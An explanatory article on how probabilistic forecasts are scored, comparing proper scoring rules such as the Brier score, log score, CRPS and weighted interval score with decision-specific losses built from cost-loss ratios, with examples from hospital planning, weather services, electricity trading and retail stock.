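# Decision-specific and standard scores for probabilistic forecasts

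## How probabilistic forecasts are usually scored

A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes of an uncertain event instead of predicting a single outcome. Weather services issue such forecasts for rain and temperature, public health agencies for epidemics, and the Bank of England for inflation. To compare forecasters or forecasting models, statisticians use scoring rules, formulas that turn a forecast and the observed outcome into a number. Almost every field now uses the same few standard rules. These measure how closely forecasts match outcomes, but not how people used the forecasts or the losses that resulted from their mistakes. A decision-specific score starts from one choice, such as how many hospital beds to staff, and adds up the losses of someone who bases that choice on the forecast. Standard and decision-specific scores sometimes rank the same forecasts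 differently, so the choice of score can determine which model a hospital or ministry uses.

### One forecast in several formats

Suppose a regional health ministry wants to know how many influenza patients its hospitals will admit next month. Its forecaster expects about 100 and describes her uncertainty with a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 100 and standard deviation 12.2. She can report the whole distribution, which gives a probability for any range of admissions, or a few quantiles, the values below which admissions will fall with a stated probability: 80 at the 5% level, 92 at 25%, 100 at 50% (the median), 108 at 75% and 120 at 95%. The 5% and 95% quantiles form a 90% prediction interval, from 80 to 120. If the ministry only needs to know whether admissions will exceed 106, the most its influenza wards can take, she can report a single probability, which is about 30% under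 her distribution.

Weather services usually run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions and treat the results, called an ensemble, as a sample from the forecast distribution. Epidemic forecasters mostly exchange quantiles, and *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) explains the practical reason. In early influenza challenges, forecasters gave a probability for each of a fixed set of bins, but COVID-19 case numbers varied so much between places and weeks that no sensible set of bins would have fitted them all.

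### Scoring a single probability

For an event that either happens or does not, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which takes the value 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Lower scores are better, here and for every score below unless noted otherwise. The ministry's forecaster gave a probability of 0.3 to "more than 106 admissions". If 110 patients arrive, her score is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, and if 100 arrive it is 0.09. A single score means little, because events with a 30% probability should happen three times in ten. Evaluators therefore average scores over many forecasts.

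The squaring has a purpose. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace it to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play to her advantage. Let q be the probability that the forecaster really believes and p the one she states. By her own lights her average score will be

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
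= p² − 2pq + q
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Her choice of p doesn't affect q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q, so she minimizes her expected score by reporting what she believes. If she believes the probability is 0.3, her expected score is 0.21 if she reports 0.3, 0.25 if she reports 0.5, and 0.30 if she reports 0. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one.

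Some natural scores fail this test. One is the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, with higher scores being better. The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting platform Metaculus gives the example of predicting whether a fair die will land on six. A forecaster who gives the true probability, 17%, scores 0.72 on average, while one who gives 5% scores 0.80. The score therefore rewards forecasters for claiming more certainty than they have.

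The logarithmic score, or log score, repairs this by taking the logarithm of the same probability:

log score = −ln(probability given to the observed outcome)

Under the log score, the ministry's forecaster scores −ln 0.3 = 1.20 if admissions exceed 106. For a numerical outcome, the log score uses the height of the forecast's density curve at the observed value. Like the Brier score, it is strictly proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily. It grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero, while a Brier score cannot exceed 1. In Metaculus' example, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% improves her score by 0.009 if she is right and worsens it by 2.3 if she is wrong.

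Some organisers have softened the rule because of this severity. FluSight, the influenza forecasting challenge of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), cut the score off at a fixed worst value, but Bracher and colleagues note that the truncated version is no longer proper. Until the 2018/19 season, FluSight also used a "multibin" variant, which gave credit for probability placed near the observed value as well as on it. This variant was meant to measure accuracy that mattered in practice, and public health officials found it easier to interpret, but it was also improper. Adjusting a score to reflect what users care about can therefore give forecasters a reason to misreport, even if the adjustment looks harmless.

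### Calibration and sharpness

A good score depends on two properties of the forecasts, calibration and sharpness. Forecasts are calibrated if their stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, if a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of full wards in each of many months, the wards will be full in about 30% of those months. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of the outcome, so a 90% interval from 95 to 105 is sharper than one from 80 to 120. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed that forecasters should make their forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

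Their simulation shows why. On each of 10,000 occasions, a computer drew an outcome from a bell curve whose centre changed from one occasion to the next. An ideal forecaster knew the centre each time. A "climatological" forecaster ignored it and always issued the long-run distribution of outcomes, as someone might forecast July temperatures from past Julys. Both were calibrated, with 90% intervals that caught 90.0% and 90.7% of the outcomes, but the ideal forecaster's intervals averaged 3.29 units wide and the climatological forecaster's 4.65. The log score, which reflects both calibration and sharpness, was 1.41 for the ideal forecaster and 1.75 for the climatological one.

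### Scoring distributions, quantiles and intervals

The ministry may have no single threshold in mind. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, deals with this by using all of them. Write F(x) for the forecast probability that the outcome is at most x, and 1{y ≤ x} for a quantity that equals 1 if the observed outcome y is at most x and 0 otherwise. Then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

At each x, the integrand is the Brier score for the event "the outcome is at most x", and the integral adds these scores over all x.

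Suppose an ensemble's three members are 90, 100 and 120 admissions, and the outcome is 110. For each threshold between 90 and 100, the forecast gives a probability of 1/3 that admissions will be at or below it. They are not, so the Brier score is 1/9, which multiplied by the 10 admissions in this range contributes 1.11. Between 100 and 110, the probability is 2/3 and admissions are still above the threshold, which contributes 4.44. Between 110 and 120, the probability is also 2/3, but admissions are now below the threshold, which contributes 1.11. Outside the range from 90 to 120, the forecast is certain and correct, so it contributes nothing. The total, 6.67, is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2018), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, give an equivalent formula for an ensemble: the average distance between members and outcome,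 minus half the average distance between pairs of members, counting each member's pairing with itself. In this example, that is 13.33 − 6.67 = 6.67.

The CRPS is in the unit of the outcome, here admissions. For a single-number forecast, it equals the absolute error, so a forecast of 100 would score 10. Evaluators can therefore compare probabilistic and point forecasts directly.

When forecasters submit only quantiles, evaluators need a score for those. For a quantile q at level τ (0.95 for the 95% quantile) the quantile score is

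τ(y − q) if the outcome y lies above q
(1 − τ)(q − y) if it lies at or below q

If a forecast's 95% quantile is 120 admissions, the penalty is 0.95 points for each admission by which the actual count exceeds 120, or 0.05 points for each admission by which it falls short. With these unequal penalties, reporting the true 95% quantile gives the best expected score.

The interval score applies the same idea to a pair of quantiles. For a central interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α,

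interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval)

A 90% interval has α = 0.1, so each admission by which the outcome misses the interval adds 20 points to the score. The forecaster's interval from 80 to 120 has a width of 40. If 130 patients arrive, the outcome misses by 10 and the score is 40 + 20 × 10 = 240. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, set out this rule in its proper form and recommended it because it penalizes width as well as misses.

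Epidemic forecasters usually submit several intervals, and the weighted interval score (WIS) combines them with the median m. For K intervals, the k-th with its own α_k,

WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (α_k/2) × (interval score of interval k)] / (K + ½)

With these weights, the WIS equals twice the average quantile score over all the submitted quantiles. Bracher and colleagues show that with many evenly spaced intervals it approximates the CRPS. The WIS also splits into the width of the intervals, a penalty for predicting too much and a penalty for predicting too little. A chart of these parts lets an evaluator see why one model beat another.

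Most evaluations also report interval coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecast intervals. Evaluators compare coverage with the intervals' stated level, so 90% intervals should contain about 90% of outcomes. Coverage checks calibration but is not a scoring rule, and a forecaster can match the stated level with needlessly wide intervals.

The scores differ widely for the same forecast error. The table shows them for the ministry's forecast under three possible outcomes. The WIS uses the median and the 50% and 90% intervals.

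| Score | 100 admissions | 110 admissions | 130 admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score for "more than 106" | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Log score for "more than 106" | 0.36 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Quantile score, 95% quantile | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Interval score, 90% interval | 40 | 40 | 240 |
| WIS | 2.4 | 5.2 | 21.2 |
| CRPS | 2.9 | 5.9 | 23.2 |

The Brier score for a single threshold is the same for 110 and 130 admissions, though the difference would probably matter to a hospital manager. The interval score is the same for 100 and 110 admissions and then increases sharply, while the CRPS and the WIS increase steadily with the size of the forecast error.

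### When proper scores disagree

Properness guarantees that the true distribution gets the best average score in the long run. In practice all forecasts are flawed, and properness doesn't guarantee that the better of two flawed forecasts will score better. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper scores can rank flawed forecasts differently even with unlimited data, and conclude that evaluators must choose the score to suit the application.

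Gneiting and Raftery compared scores on 16,015 two-day forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest of North America. The five-member ensemble behind these forecasts was overconfident, with typical errors 1.55 times as large as its spread. They turned each ensemble into a bell curve, multiplied its spread by a factor and looked for the factor with the best average score. The best factor was 1.62 under the CRPS and 2.41 under the log score, so both favoured wider forecasts. Under two improper scores that simply credit probability placed on or near the outcome, the best factors were 0.05 and 0.02, which would make the already overconfident forecasts nearly certain.

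Bracher and colleagues give an example closer to the ministry's problem. Forecast F has an expected value of 60 cases and a wide spread. Forecast G has an expected value of 80 and a narrower spread. The actual count is 190, far above both. F gets the better log score (9.37 against 9.69) because its wider spread leaves slightly more probability at 190. G gets the better WIS (87.8 against 103.9) because its quantiles are nearer to 190. Bracher and colleagues argue that G would have been more useful if the numbers were hospital beds. Its 95% quantile was 128 beds and F's was 118, so a planner preparing for a bad case would have had a smaller shortfall with G. They add that the log score may suit a setting in which a single badly misguided forecast has severe consequences.

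### Skill scores

A CRPS of 6 admissions may be excellent in a volatile winter and poor in a quiet one. A skill score therefore compares a forecaster's average score S with the average score of some simple reference forecast over the same occasions:

skill = (S − S_reference) / (S_perfect − S_reference)

For the Brier score, the CRPS and the WIS, a perfect forecast scores 0, so the skill score simplifies to 1 − S/S_reference. An average CRPS of 6 against a reference of 8 gives a skill of 0.25. A skill of zero means the forecast did no better than the reference, and a negative skill means it did worse. Weather forecasters normally use climatology, the historical record for the place and season, as the reference. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For the Brier score, at least, the gain from misreporting fades as the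 number of independent forecasts grows.

### Which fields use which score

Weather centres rely on the CRPS. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) bases its main headline score for ensemble forecasts on CRPS skill for temperature about 1.5 km above the ground. The score is the lead time at which that skill, averaged over the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, falls below 25%. Richardson, in *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, reports that forecasts nine to ten days ahead are now as good as forecasts four to five days ahead were in the late 1990s. The World Meteorological Organization uses the same skill score when global centres exchange results. In 2026 ECMWF also used the CRPS to compare its physics-based ensemble with its machine-learned one.

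Epidemic forecasting has moved from the log score to the WIS. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of the log score for seasons up to 2019/20, when teams forecast visits for influenza-like illness, and a log-transformed relative WIS for later seasons, when they forecast hospital admissions. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which pooled American forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions, asked each team for a median and 11 intervals (23 quantiles) and adopted the WIS to suit that format. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) reports WIS, WIS relative to other models, and coverage; in 2021–22 only six of 23 models beat a simple baseline. The best model can still depend on the measure. In the *season summary 2025* from Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, PSI-PROF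 had the best WIS of the influenza models (128.6, against 140.8 for the ensemble), but CEPH-Rtrend_fluH had the smallest absolute error.

Some forecasting tournaments, in which people give probabilities for political and economic events, use the Brier score, and others use the log score. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes a Brier score that adds the squared differences for "yes" and for "no", so it runs from 0 to 2 and the ministry's 0.49 would be 0.98 there. The site ranks people by how far they beat the crowd's median score. Metaculus prefers the log score because it is more sensitive to probabilities below 10% or above 90%, where the most consequential events tend to lie, and ranks tournament entrants by how far their log scores exceed everyone else's. Ranking people against a crowd can reward manipulation. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*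 (2021) gives the example of a forecaster who makes her own forecasts look better by filling puppet accounts with bad ones.

In 2026, ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with human forecasters, moved to the Brier Index. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define it in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%, so an average Brier score of 0.25 becomes 50% and 0.09 becomes 70%. Higher is better. They first described the index as strictly proper, but added a correction in March 2026. It is not strictly proper because the square root of a single Brier score is the absolute error, and a forecaster minimises expected absolute error by always stating 0 or 1. The leaderboard's order did not change, because taking the square root of average Brier scores keeps them in the same order.

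None of these formulas contains a term for beds, staff or money. Bracher and colleagues acknowledge that the right score arguably depends on what different errors cost, and they leave the preferences of health officials for later research. Those costs vary between ministries. One may be able to open a spare ward for very little, while another must cancel operations to do it, so they have different cost-loss ratios (the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents). If one model has a lower WIS than another over a whole winter, will a ministry that plans its beds by that model be better off?

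## Why an accurate forecast need not be a useful one

A ministry that plans beds using the model with the lower WIS will often do better, but it can also do worse, because a forecast can be good in more than one way. The meteorologist Allan Murphy distinguished three kinds of goodness in *What is a good forecast?* (1993). Consistency is the match between what a forecaster believes and what she states. Quality is the match between her forecasts and what happens. Value is the benefit to people who use the forecasts to make decisions.

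Proper scoring rules measure quality and encourage consistency, since they give forecasters no reason to misreport what they believe. Other people can't easily check consistency directly, as Brooks and Doswell (1996) point out, because only the forecaster knows what she believes. Value depends on facts that comparing forecasts with outcomes can't reveal, such as what the user can do and what it would cost. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote Murphy's remark that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value" and acquire it only by influencing decisions.

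The same forecasts can be worth millions to one user and nothing to another. Doswell and Brooks, in *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services*, describe a study of one airline's international flights to Sydney. The airline's pilots had to load extra fuel for a possible diversion only when poor weather was forecast at the airport. This saved about 7 million Australian dollars a year compared with carrying extra fuel on every flight, and a 1% gain in forecast accuracy would have added more than 1 million. Most airlines at the time loaded the extra fuel whatever the forecast, so the forecasts saved them nothing.

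### Deciding whether to act

To calculate a forecast's value, an analyst needs a loss function, a table or formula that gives the cost of each action under each outcome. Suppose a spare influenza ward costs the ministry €1 million a month. If the regular wards overflow and there is no spare ward, cancelled operations and transfers to other regions cost €10 million. The spare ward prevents this entire loss.

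| | Wards overflow | Wards do not overflow |
|---|---|---|
| Open the spare ward | €1 million | €1 million |
| Do not open it | €10 million | €0 |

Let p be the forecast probability of an overflow. Opening the ward costs €1 million whatever happens, while leaving it closed costs 10p million on average. The best action under the forecast, which statisticians call the Bayes act, is the action with the lowest expected loss if the forecast is taken as true. The ministry should therefore open the ward when 10p is greater than 1, which means at any probability above 10%. For a general cost of protection C and a preventable loss L, a user should protect when

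p × L > C, or equivalently p > C/L

C/L is the user's cost-loss ratio. The ministry's forecaster gave a 30% probability of more than 106 admissions. At that probability, leaving the ward closed would cost €3 million on average, so the ministry should open it. It should also open the ward at a probability of 12%, although the beds would stand empty in about seven months out of eight. An empty ward would not show that the decision was wrong.

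Meteorologists have used the cost-loss model since the early twentieth century. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* collects estimates of cost-loss ratios: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading aircraft fuel and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. All these users should act at low probabilities. A road manager with a ratio of 0.125 grits the roads whether the forecast probability of ice is 40% or 80%, so she gains nothing from a forecaster who can tell the two apart.

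The model simplifies by expressing every consequence as a number and assuming that the user cares only about long-run average expense, not about the risk of a single ruinous month. It also assumes that the user can take the probabilities at face value. If overflows follow 5% forecasts 15% of the time, a ministry that trusts the 5% will wrongly leave its ward closed. Richardson notes that forecasters can usually correct this by relabelling their probabilities to match past frequencies.

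When a user always takes the best action under the forecast, the resulting loss is a proper score. The true probabilities lead to the action with the lowest expected loss, so no other forecast can do better on average. The loss is not strictly proper, because other forecasts can do equally well. Forecasts of 30% and 90%, for example, both lead this ministry to open the ward, so its loss is the same.

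### Deciding how much to buy

Many decisions are about quantities, such as how many beds to prepare or how many vaccine doses to order. Suppose the ministry pays €1,000 for each extra bed it prepares and loses €20,000 for each patient who arrives to find none. If it has already planned q beds, one more costs C = €1,000 in any case and prevents a loss of L = €20,000 only if admissions exceed q. Adding the bed pays as long as

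L × P(admissions > q) > C
P(admissions ≤ q) < 1 − C/L

The ministry should prepare enough beds to reach the 1 − C/L quantile of the forecast distribution, which is the 95% quantile because its cost-loss ratio, C/L, is 0.05. The forecaster expects 100 admissions, but her 95% quantile is 120, so the ministry should prepare 120 beds. If a bed cost €5,000, the ratio would be 0.25 and the ministry should prepare 108 beds, the 75% quantile. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must decide in the morning how many papers to stock.

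The ministry's regret is the loss it incurs beyond that of someone who knew the number of patients in advance. If 130 patients arrive, ten have no bed, which costs €200,000. Someone who knew this in advance would have spent €10,000 on ten more beds, so the regret is €190,000. If 100 patients arrive, 20 beds stand empty and the regret is €20,000. Dividing these regrets by L gives 9.5 and 1.0, which are the forecast's quantile scores at the 95% level. The quantile score at that level is therefore a decision-specific score for this ministry.

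The weighted interval score (WIS) averages the score for the 95% quantile with the scores for the median and every other quantile that forecasters submit, but only the 95% quantile affects how many beds the ministry prepares. A model can therefore have the best WIS because its median and lower quantiles are good, even if its 95% quantile is too low in most winters.

### Relative economic value

A loss in euros depends on the size of the hospital system as well as on the forecast. Meteorologists therefore compare a user's expense with two benchmarks. One is the expense of a user who knows only the historical frequency o of the event. She can protect every time, at a cost of C, or never, at an average loss of oL, and she picks whichever is cheaper. The other is the expense of a user with perfect foresight, who protects only when the event is coming:

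E_history = min(C, oL)
E_perfect = oC

If E_forecast is the average expense of a user who acts on the forecast, its relative economic value is

V = (E_history − E_forecast) / (E_history − E_perfect)

V is the saving from using the forecast instead of historical frequencies, divided by the saving a perfect forecast would give. It is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that saves nothing, and negative if the user would have done better to ignore the forecast.

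The value of a forecast varies widely between users. Richardson calculated it for ECMWF's five-day-ahead forecasts of more than 1 mm of rain or snow in a day during the winter of 2001–02. A single model run gave users with a cost-loss ratio of about 0.3 some 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, but had no value for users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. The probabilities from the ensemble were worth more to every user because each could act at their own probability threshold.

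For any yes/no forecast, the relative value is highest for users whose cost-loss ratio equals the frequency of the event. Without a forecast, always protecting and never protecting would cost these users the same on average, so they have the most to gain from information. Their relative value equals the hit rate (the share of events for which the forecast was "yes") minus the false alarm rate (the share of non-events for which it was "yes"). Other users weigh hits and false alarms differently, so a single number cannot describe a forecast's value to every user.

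Richardson's results for heavy rain (more than 20 mm in a day) show that forecasts with a low overall score can still be valuable to particular users. Such rain fell on about 2% of occasions. The ensemble's Brier skill score was only 0.06, so it was barely more accurate than forecasts based on the historical record, but some users with low cost-loss ratios got about 60% of the value of perfect forecasts. The Brier skill score was low because it is equivalent to an average over users with every ratio from 0 to 1, and most of these users gain little from forecasts of a rare event.

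A more detailed model can also be worth less than a coarse one. *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, a training page from the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction, compares one high-resolution run with an ensemble of 14 coarser runs that together needed similar computing power. For forecasts one day ahead, the single run was worth more only to users whose potential loss was between two and five times the cost of protection. For forecasts three or more days ahead, the ensemble was worth more to every user.

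### When the more accurate forecast is worth less

A forecast can have a better score but a lower value than another, as this constructed example shows. Suppose the ministry tests two models over 100 months, and the wards overflow in 20 of them. The table groups the months by the probabilities the models gave.

| Months | Overflows | Probability from model A | Probability from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
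| 60 | 0 | 5% | 0% |
| 20 | 4 | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 6 | 60% | 80% |
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 80% |

Both models are perfectly calibrated. For example, model A gave 5% in 80 months, and the wards overflowed in four of them. Model A's average Brier score is 0.062 and model B's is 0.064, so model A is slightly more accurate.

The ministry opens its spare ward when the probability exceeds 10%. With model A, it opens the ward in 20 months, which costs €20 million, and is unprepared in four others, which costs €40 million, for a total of €60 million. With model B, it opens the ward in 40 months, which costs €40 million, and is never unprepared. Always opening the ward would cost €100 million, and the cost with perfect foresight would be €20 million, so model A's relative value is 0.5 and model B's is 0.75.

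Model A has the better Brier score because it separates months with a 60% risk from months in which an overflow is certain, but the ministry opens the ward in all of them. Model B separates months with a 20% risk from months with no risk, which is the distinction the ministry needs. The ranking would be reversed for a ministry whose spare ward cost €7 million. Its threshold would be 70%, and its total would be €170 million with model A and €180 million with model B.

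Doswell and Brooks credit the general point to a 1987 paper by Murphy and Martin Ehrendorfer, who showed that forecasts with the same level of accuracy can have a range of values for the same user. Where the ranges for two levels of accuracy overlap, the more accurate forecast can be worth less. Murphy and Ehrendorfer say this happens because accuracy has several aspects and no single number captures them all.

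Doswell and Brooks illustrate this with an imaginary weather service that is always wrong, forecasting rain before every dry day and sun before every wet one. Its accuracy could not be worse, but a sensible user would prepare for the opposite of each forecast and do very well. They admit that this case is contrived and add a more ordinary one. An agency can detect more storms by issuing more warnings, but it may also raise more false alarms, and a user who pays for protection after every warning can end up worse off. Doswell and Brooks still think most users are unlikely to gain from a fall in accuracy. But they conclude that no accuracy measure suits every user, and that forecasters must work with users to estimate value from those users' actual costs and losses.

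A more accurate probability forecast can also be worth less when there are more than two possible outcomes. *On the Nature of the Nonexistence of Ordinal Relationships* shows this for fruit growers who face frosts and freezes and choose between three actions under three possible weather outcomes. Murphy later concluded that value may not rise steadily with quality unless evaluators take the different aspects of quality into account.

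### Forecast errors and trading profits

Markets are convenient for testing how much the gap between accuracy and usefulness matters, because researchers can work out what a trader would have earned from each forecast. According to *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy*, however, standard textbooks on economic forecasting hardly mention decision theory as a way to evaluate forecasts, although meteorologists have long used it.

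Leitch and Tanner (1991) asked why firms paid for professional forecasts when the usual error statistics often showed that a naive model did about as well. Their paper, *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, was an early test that compared profits with the mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. It found only a very weak relationship. For interest rates, profits were much more closely related to how often a forecast got the direction of change right. A trader who bets on a rise of 0.1 points makes money if the rate rises by a full point, although her forecast was off by 0.9. If she bets on a fall of 0.1 and the rate rises by 0.1, she loses money although her forecast was off by only 0.2.

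The owner of a battery connected to the power grid buys electricity in the cheapest hours of the day and sells it in the most expensive ones, so she needs to know when prices will be low and high. A forecast that is €20 too high in every hour has large errors but leads to the same trades as a perfect forecast. *Statistical and economic evaluation of forecasts in electricity markets* (Maciejowska, Lipiecki and Uniejewski, 2025) gives an example of two price forecasts that both have an RMSE of 10 and an MAE of 9. Trading on the one that follows the shape of the day's prices earns €24.68, while trading on the other earns €0.16.

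They then produced 192 forecasts of hourly German electricity prices for 2020 to 2024 and simulated the profits of two batteries, one of which could charge faster. These were point forecasts, without probabilities. The table shows how strongly, ignoring the sign, four measures of a forecast correlated with its profits. A value of 1 would mean that the measure ranked the forecasts exactly as profit did.

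| Measure | Faster battery | Slower battery |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| MAE | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Match between the forecast and actual order of the day's prices | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Price difference between the chosen and the best hours | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The price difference does so well because it is almost a calculation of lost profit. The match in the order of prices is a more general measure, and it also did far better than the standard error measures. In 2024 the best of the 192 forecasts earned the faster battery €19 more per megawatt-hour than the worst. But all were reasonably good. From 2021 to 2024, even the worst earned the faster battery between 71% and 81% of the profit available with perfect foresight. The weak correlations therefore mostly concern the choice between decent forecasts.

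Evidence on probabilistic price forecasts is newer. *Ranking probabilistic forecasting models with different loss functions* (2024) found no earlier study linking their statistical scores to their economic performance. Hirsch and Ziel (2026), in *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies*, compared seven models that varied much more in quality, with a CRPS ranging from 56.3 for a forecast based on historical averages to 10.8 for the best. When a battery owner simply maximised expected profit, the models with the best scores also earned the most.

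The rankings diverged when the owner was cautious and tried to limit losses on bad days. At the two most cautious settings, a model with a CRPS of 13.5 produced the highest profits. But it understated the risks, and its profits fell below the forecast floor more often than they should have. Its extra profit probably came from risks that a cautious owner had not meant to take, so total profit was the wrong measure of its value to her.

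Hirsch and Ziel also found that a popular test of price forecasts can reward forecasters for misreporting their uncertainty. The trader offers to buy in the cheap hour at any price up to a high quantile of the forecast and to sell in the expensive hour at any price down to a low quantile. Exaggerating the uncertainty raises the buying limit and lowers the selling limit, so more trades go through. In a simulation with average prices of 50 and 100 and a standard deviation of 10, a forecaster who did this earned more than one who reported the true distribution. The profit was not a proper score because the fixed trading rule was not the best action under the forecast.

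Even a sound trading rule tests only part of a forecast. The owner of a battery that charges in one hour needs to know only which hours of the day will be cheapest and most expensive. Hirsch and Ziel constructed forecasts that identified these two hours correctly but were badly wrong about the rest of the day. Trading on them earned as much as trading on a perfect forecast for that battery, but they did poorly for batteries that need two or four hours to charge. An owner who might change her equipment therefore has reason to check an all-purpose score as well.

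### Stock costs in retail

Shops face the newsvendor problem every day, and unsold food and empty shelves have very different costs. Entrants in the M5 competition forecast sales at the American retailer Walmart, and researchers can use its large public dataset to test forecasts against stock costs.

Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2025), in *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance*, produced quantile forecasts from these data with popular methods and simulated the costs of holding stock, placing orders and losing sales. Accuracy mattered more when holding stock cost at least as much as losing sales. When lost sales cost more, the most accurate method was not always the best for the shop, especially for products that sell only occasionally and for shops that reorder often and receive deliveries quickly. This may be because, under the quantile rule, a shop with expensive lost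 sales stocks up to a high quantile of demand, and a forecast can be accurate overall but poor at that quantile.

Better forecasting still tends to save money. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested seven methods on part of the M5 food data in a newsvendor simulation. The machine-learning methods, especially the deep neural networks, consistently led to lower stock costs and better customer service than the classical ones. *Better Forecasts or More Appropriate Stock Control Policies?* (Theodorou and Spiliotis, 2023) also found that more accurate forecasts generally lowered costs in the M5 data, but that shops could save more by improving the rule that turns a forecast into an order.

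## The users assumed by the Brier score and the CRPS

A standard score is mathematically the same kind of measure as a bill in euros, because every proper scoring rule equals the loss of someone who takes the action that is best according to the forecast. The Brier score and the CRPS add up the losses of a population of such users, with equal weight on every cost-loss ratio from 0 to 1. Whether these scores suit a particular ministry therefore depends on how closely the ministry resembles that population.

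### From a loss function to a score

Anyone with a loss function can build a scoring rule from it in two steps. First, take the forecast as true and find the best action under it. Then wait for the outcome and charge the forecast with the loss that this action actually caused. If a(F) is the best action under forecast F,

score(F, y) = loss(a(F), y)

For the ministry with the spare ward, a probability above 10% scores 1 million euros. A probability of 10% or less scores 10 million euros if the wards overflow and 0 if they do not.

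Such a score is always proper, as the ministry's was, and the proof is short. Suppose the forecaster believes G but considers reporting some other forecast F. Write E_G for the average over outcomes that follow G. By definition, a(G) is the action with the lowest expected loss under G, so

E_G[loss(a(G), Y)] ≤ E_G[loss(a(F), Y)]

The left side is her expected score if she reports what she believes, and the right side is her expected score if she reports F. No other report has a better expected score than the one she believes.

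*Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) notes that this works for almost any decision problem, whatever actions are available. Each forecast must have a best action, and the analyst must choose in advance which action to use when two are equally good.

Statisticians often pick a feature of the forecast distribution, such as its mean or a quantile, and then look for loss functions that make this feature the best action. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (2023) starts instead from a loss that matters to health officials and calls the resulting scores "Bayes scoring rules".

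The same two steps can repair an improper score, as *Properization* (2018) shows. The absolute error |p − y| is improper because a forecaster does best by stating 0 or 1. The evaluator can make this choice for her by replacing any probability above 50% with 1 and any other with 0, then taking the absolute error. The new score is 0 if she was on the right side of 50% and 1 otherwise. It is proper, but it gives forecasts of 51% and 99% the same score.

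The average of this repaired score is the error rate. Accuracy, the share of cases a yes/no classifier gets right, is one minus the error rate. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three, where more than half of the papers used it. Fewer than 15% used the Brier score. Accuracy corresponds to a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.5, for whom a false alarm is as bad as a miss. In prostate cancer screening, such a user would consider an unnecessary treatment as bad as a missed fatal cancer.

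Conversely, every proper scoring rule comes from some loss function. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) gives a two-line proof in which the decision is which forecast to report and the loss is the score itself. Because the rule is proper, reporting one's belief is a best action, so the two steps above return the original score. The proof is correct but not very informative, since its imaginary user only reports forecasts. For yes/no events, a more useful result links each proper score to users who must decide whether to protect themselves.

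### One elementary score for each cost-loss ratio

Consider a user with cost-loss ratio c, who protects when the forecast probability p exceeds c. If she protects and nothing happens, her regret is the cost of protection. If the event catches her unprotected, it is the loss minus that cost, which even a user with perfect foresight would have paid. In units of the loss L:

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
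|---|---|---|
| She protects (p > c) | 0 | c |
| She does not protect (p ≤ c) | 1 − c | 0 |

This regret is the elementary score S_c(p, y). For the ministry, c is 0.1 and L is €10 million, so an unnecessary ward costs it 0.1 × 10 = €1 million in regret and a missed overflow costs 0.9 × 10 = €9 million. Forecasts rank the same by regret as by total expense, because the difference between the two depends only on the outcome.

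Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, proved that one general method of comparing forecasters covers both all proper scoring rules and all simple decisions between two actions. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, trace the underlying result back to a paper of 1966 by Shuford, Albert and Massengill. Apart from technical conditions, it states that every proper score for a yes/no event is a weighted sum of elementary scores:

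score(p, y) = ∫ S_c(p, y) w(c) dc

The integral runs over all ratios c from 0 to 1, and w(c) is the nonnegative weight on users with ratio c. The score may also include a term that depends only on the outcome. Conversely, every choice of nonnegative weights gives a proper score.

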